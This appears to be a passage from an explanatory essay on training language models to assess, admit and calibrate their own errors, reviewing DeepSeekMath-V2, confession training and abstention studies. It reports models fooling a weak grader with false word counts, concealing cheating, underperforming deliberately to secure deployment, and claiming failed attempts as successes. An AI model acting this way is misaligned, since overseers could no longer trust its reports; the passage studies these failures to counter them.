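DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 IMO, for 83.3% of the points. It solved 4 of 6 from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. DeepSeek's experts, not the competitions' graders, marked the proofs. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 grader reports on each, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. These results are therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a single attempt.

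There is less evidence about the self-assessments. Shao and colleagues had the model attempt each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist 32 times, then selected the proof it had scored highest for each problem. The company's grader rated the selected proofs much higher than the average attempt. On competition problems that the model did not fully solve, they say it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs, but they don't report how often.

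They also did not train an otherwise identical version without the self-assessment reward. The writer started as a copy of the grader, so it may have learned to find flaws from the grader's training. Its instructions may also have helped, since they told it to give itself full marks only if it could find no flaws and warned that it would be caught and penalized if it cheated.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training models to solve problems with training them to check solutions in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. For each of three small models, they trained one copy to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right. Both copies then judged solutions from a different model.

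| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The copies trained to check also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. This supports rewarding self-assessment directly, at least in the two smaller models. But the labels came from checking final answers, which doesn't detect gaps in the reasoning.

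### Credit for declining to answer

A simpler reward gives credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This is the exam penalty described earlier, set so that answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 when it is 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, which doesn't fit its formula.)

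Just telling models about a penalty for wrong answers does little to make them abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of the answers wrong.

The researchers then included the penalty in the training reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. These are the model's results on the harder problems in MATH.

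| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 for wrong answers nearly halved them and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced right answers by about 26 points and wrong ones by about 9. That much caution may be justified, because with a penalty of 10 a model should answer only when it is more than 91% sure.

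A larger penalty can stop a model from answering at all. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a smaller model abstain every time. Training can't easily reverse this because every advantage is then zero.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

c − (q − c)²

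where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p, and the reward is then p². The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state an honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it never beats an honest attempt on average. This isn't true of some other confidence scores. With a logarithmic score in place of the squared error, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would average about −0.19, so the deliberate mistake would earn more.

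Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. In the table, calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
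| HotpotQA, answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, answers and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the stated confidence became much more reliable, although it was still off by more than 20 points on other subjects.

DeepSeekMath-V2's self-assessment reward doesn't encourage this kind of honesty about moderate doubt. It uses the absolute difference between the model's self-score and the proof's actual score, rather than the squared difference. A model that thinks its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0 therefore does best to claim 1, which hides its doubt.

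But rewards for abstention and calibration, like the exam rules, don't depend on the argument. If the solver who wrote "Clearly there are no others" is rightly 90% sure that the answer is 2, Damani and colleagues' reward has an expected value of 0.81, the same as for a full derivation with the same chance of error. A reader who sees an honest "90%" learns that something could be wrong, but not that the solver never ruled out a third pair. To reward the solver for admitting that gap, someone has to judge the argument.

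### Confessions with their own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, a separate report that it gives on request after its main answer. The confession lists the requirements the answer should have met, assesses whether it met them, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and receive more for admitting it.

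In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, not just those with misbehavior. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. An honest confession earns more reward on average than a false denial if the grader is more likely to accept it. The grader should be, because checking one specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for problems. In the example of the missing proof, the grader misses the gap 40% of the time, so naming the unproved claim earns more if the grader confirms it more than 40% of the time. Confessions could therefore work even with a grader that misses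 most gaps, provided it can recognise a gap when the model points it out. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward lacks this advantage because an admission has to match a score that the grader gave without seeing the admission.

OpenAI tested the idea by having a weak grader score letters whose sentences were supposed to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the grader by putting false word counts after its sentences. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

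A gap in a proof can be harder to confirm than a miscounted sentence, even after someone points it out, especially for a grader that fills in missing steps. Such a grader might treat a true admission as a mistake. A model could also admit a small omission but not a serious one, and might still get full marks if the grader missed the serious one. OpenAI's tests covered broken instructions, cheating and invented facts, but not gaps in proofs.

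Almost all the missing confessions occurred because the model was confused, for example because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training may therefore reduce concealment, but it is unlikely to reveal a gap the model hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues note that the fixed format may also miss problems nobody thought to ask about. In a later version, training generally made confessions more explicit, but the model did worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of those failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a high score that would have prevented its deployment.

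If a proof uses "clearly" in place of a missing step, a confession also leaves that step missing and gives the model no new reason to add it. Training a model to confess could change how it writes its main answers, since both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model writes.

### Models that stop admitting failure

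A reward can reinforce admissions only if the model sometimes makes them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report failed attempts at a number puzzle. They then trained 20 copies with a reward for solving the puzzle but none for the reports. After this training, the copies solved 34% to 49% of the test puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. The average admission rate was 63%, compared with 68% before this training. Ten copies ended above the starting rate and ten below.

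Admissions became more common in some runs and less common in others, as one would expect if the reward did not depend on them. In separate coding experiments, directly rewarding the reports increased them or brought them back while the model still wrote them occasionally, but not once they had disappeared.

Feng and colleagues also tried penalizing the model, on failed attempts, for drifting from its starting behavior. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of failures that the model claimed as successes from 27% to 14%. All of these failures were wrong answers that a program could detect, so the study doesn't show how often models admit a gap in the reasoning behind a right answer.

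### False modesty

Models can also abstain too often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with a stated confidence threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording rather than weighing their chances of being right against the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a milder case, in which GPT-4o abstained half the time when it was 80% confident and the threshold was about 46%, even though its confidence was high enough that it should have answered.

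Models can also confess to faults they don't have. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models about hidden bad habits, and a comparison model with no implanted habit still produced a detailed, sinister-sounding confession. In a proof, an empty admission might be a remark that "some details may need checking", which is true of almost any proof and tells the reader nothing. A reward for admitting gaps should therefore require the model to name the unproved claim, and a grader should check that the gap is real.

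DeepSeekMath-V2's second grader checks whether the flaws reported in a self-assessment are real. If the writer invents flaws in a sound proof and the second grader rejects them all, the self-assessment earns nothing and the total reward falls from 1 to 0.76. But this protection fails if the graders are too strict. Suppose they treat a routine omission as a flaw and give a sound proof 0.5. The writer then earns 0.62 by also calling the omission a flaw, and at most 0.50 by correctly calling the proof complete.
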